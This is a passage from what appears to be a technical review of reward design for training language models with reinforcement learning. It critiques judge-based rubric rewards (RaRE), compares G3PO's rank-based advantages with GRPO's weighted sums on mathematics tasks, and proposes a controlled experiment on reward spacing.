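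The rule for disputed responses has the same weakness. If one judge always graded 1.3 points higher than the other on the five-point scale, the judges would agree on the order of responses and the gaps between them, yet a 30% cut-off would discard every response. Real judges do differ in severity. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher grade to 99.6% of the disputed responses.

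It is hard to tell which part of RaRE produces the gain. Adding confidence weights appears to raise the score from 0.295 to 0.364, but the grading scale also changed, from 1–10 to 1–5. The cut-off had erratic effects too. With DeepSeek and Gemini as judges, the score on a subset of 1,000 test questions was 0.330 with a cut-off of 30% and 0.273 with 35%, although these cut-offs discarded only 5% and 2% of responses respectively. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench reflect the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs. On science questions, where Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained each policy five times, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

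On the same 1,000 questions, policies trained on win rates from comparisons scored 0.312 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 0.306 with DeepSeek and 0.172 with Gemini. Policies trained on overall grades scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.310 with the same judges. The advantage of comparisons in the tournament experiments evidently does not extend to every judge and task.

### Same order, different spacing

Pronesti and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of spacing, although they did not set out to. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with two signals: whether the final answer was correct, and a score between 0 and 1 from a model that assesses the reasoning. G3PO ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, orders the responses within each set by reasoning score, and then applies GOPO's formula to the ranks.

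They compared G3PO with ordinary GRPO on a weighted sum of the two signals, with weight $\alpha$ on correctness and $1-\alpha$ on the reasoning score. The table shows the advantages each method gives to an invented group of four responses. The last row shows the trained models' average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Response | Sum, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Sum, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Sum, $\alpha = 0.8$ | G3PO |
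|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Correct, reasoning 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Incorrect, reasoning 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.67 |
| Incorrect, reasoning 0.3 | −1.39 | −1.32 | −1.11 | −2 |
| **Accuracy after training** | 36.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's lead to the strict priority it gives to correct answers. But they note that any weight above 0.5 also puts every correct response above every incorrect one. A weight of exactly 0.5 does the same, apart from possible ties. The last three columns therefore rank the responses identically and differ only in spacing and size, yet accuracy ranges from 37.5% to 42.1%.

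If those differences are real, the spacing or size of the advantages matters a lot. But each mathematics result comes from one training run, and spacing alone does not explain the pattern. When G3PO's advantages in the example are scaled down to GRPO's size, the correct responses get 1.34 and 0.45, almost the same as with $\alpha = 0.5$, yet G3PO scored 4.6 points higher. In real groups the reasoning scores may bunch together, which would make the two methods differ more.

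Pronesti and colleagues also trained on each signal alone, with GRPO and with ranks. Ranks did slightly better than GRPO on reasoning scores (37.1% against 36.4%) but worse on correctness (36.0% against 37.4%). Correctness is a pass/fail reward with only one gap, so spacing cannot explain that loss. If tied responses share their average rank, GOPO's formula gives exactly twice the RLOO advantages, which differ from GRPO's in size and in how much weight each prompt gets. If the program broke ties arbitrarily, it added noise. Either way, something other than spacing could move accuracy by 1.4 points, twice the gain from ranks on reasoning scores.

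Methods that rank responses identically also diverged with longer training. After three times the usual number of steps, the average reasoning score had risen from 0.65 to 0.91 under GRPO on the plain sum of the two signals, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Under G3PO, the reasoning score rose only from 0.64 to 0.77, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With a plain sum, a response's reward keeps increasing with its reasoning score, whereas ranks limit the gain. The spacing between rewards may therefore affect how strongly training pushes a policy toward a flawed score, even when the order is the same.

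Razin and colleagues also kept the order of responses fixed. They relabelled the reward so that it separated responses less, and the policy improved more slowly. Their rewards came from a scoring model, while Pronesti and colleagues used checked answers and reasoning scores. Neither experiment used a judge's rubric grades, which are coarser, noisier and more often tied.

A direct test with rubric grades would use the same judge, rubric and policy throughout and compare rewards based on the plain grades, their squares, their ranks and perhaps values people assigned to each grade in advance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average squared advantage would be the same in every group whose grades differ. This would remove the difference in size that complicates the GOPO results. Tied responses would share a rank. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary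 by chance, and people or a judge not used in training would score them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained their best medical model in about an hour on eight GPUs, and the two judges cost $4.46. At that rate, five runs of each of four versions would take about 20 hours and cost less than $100 in judging fees.
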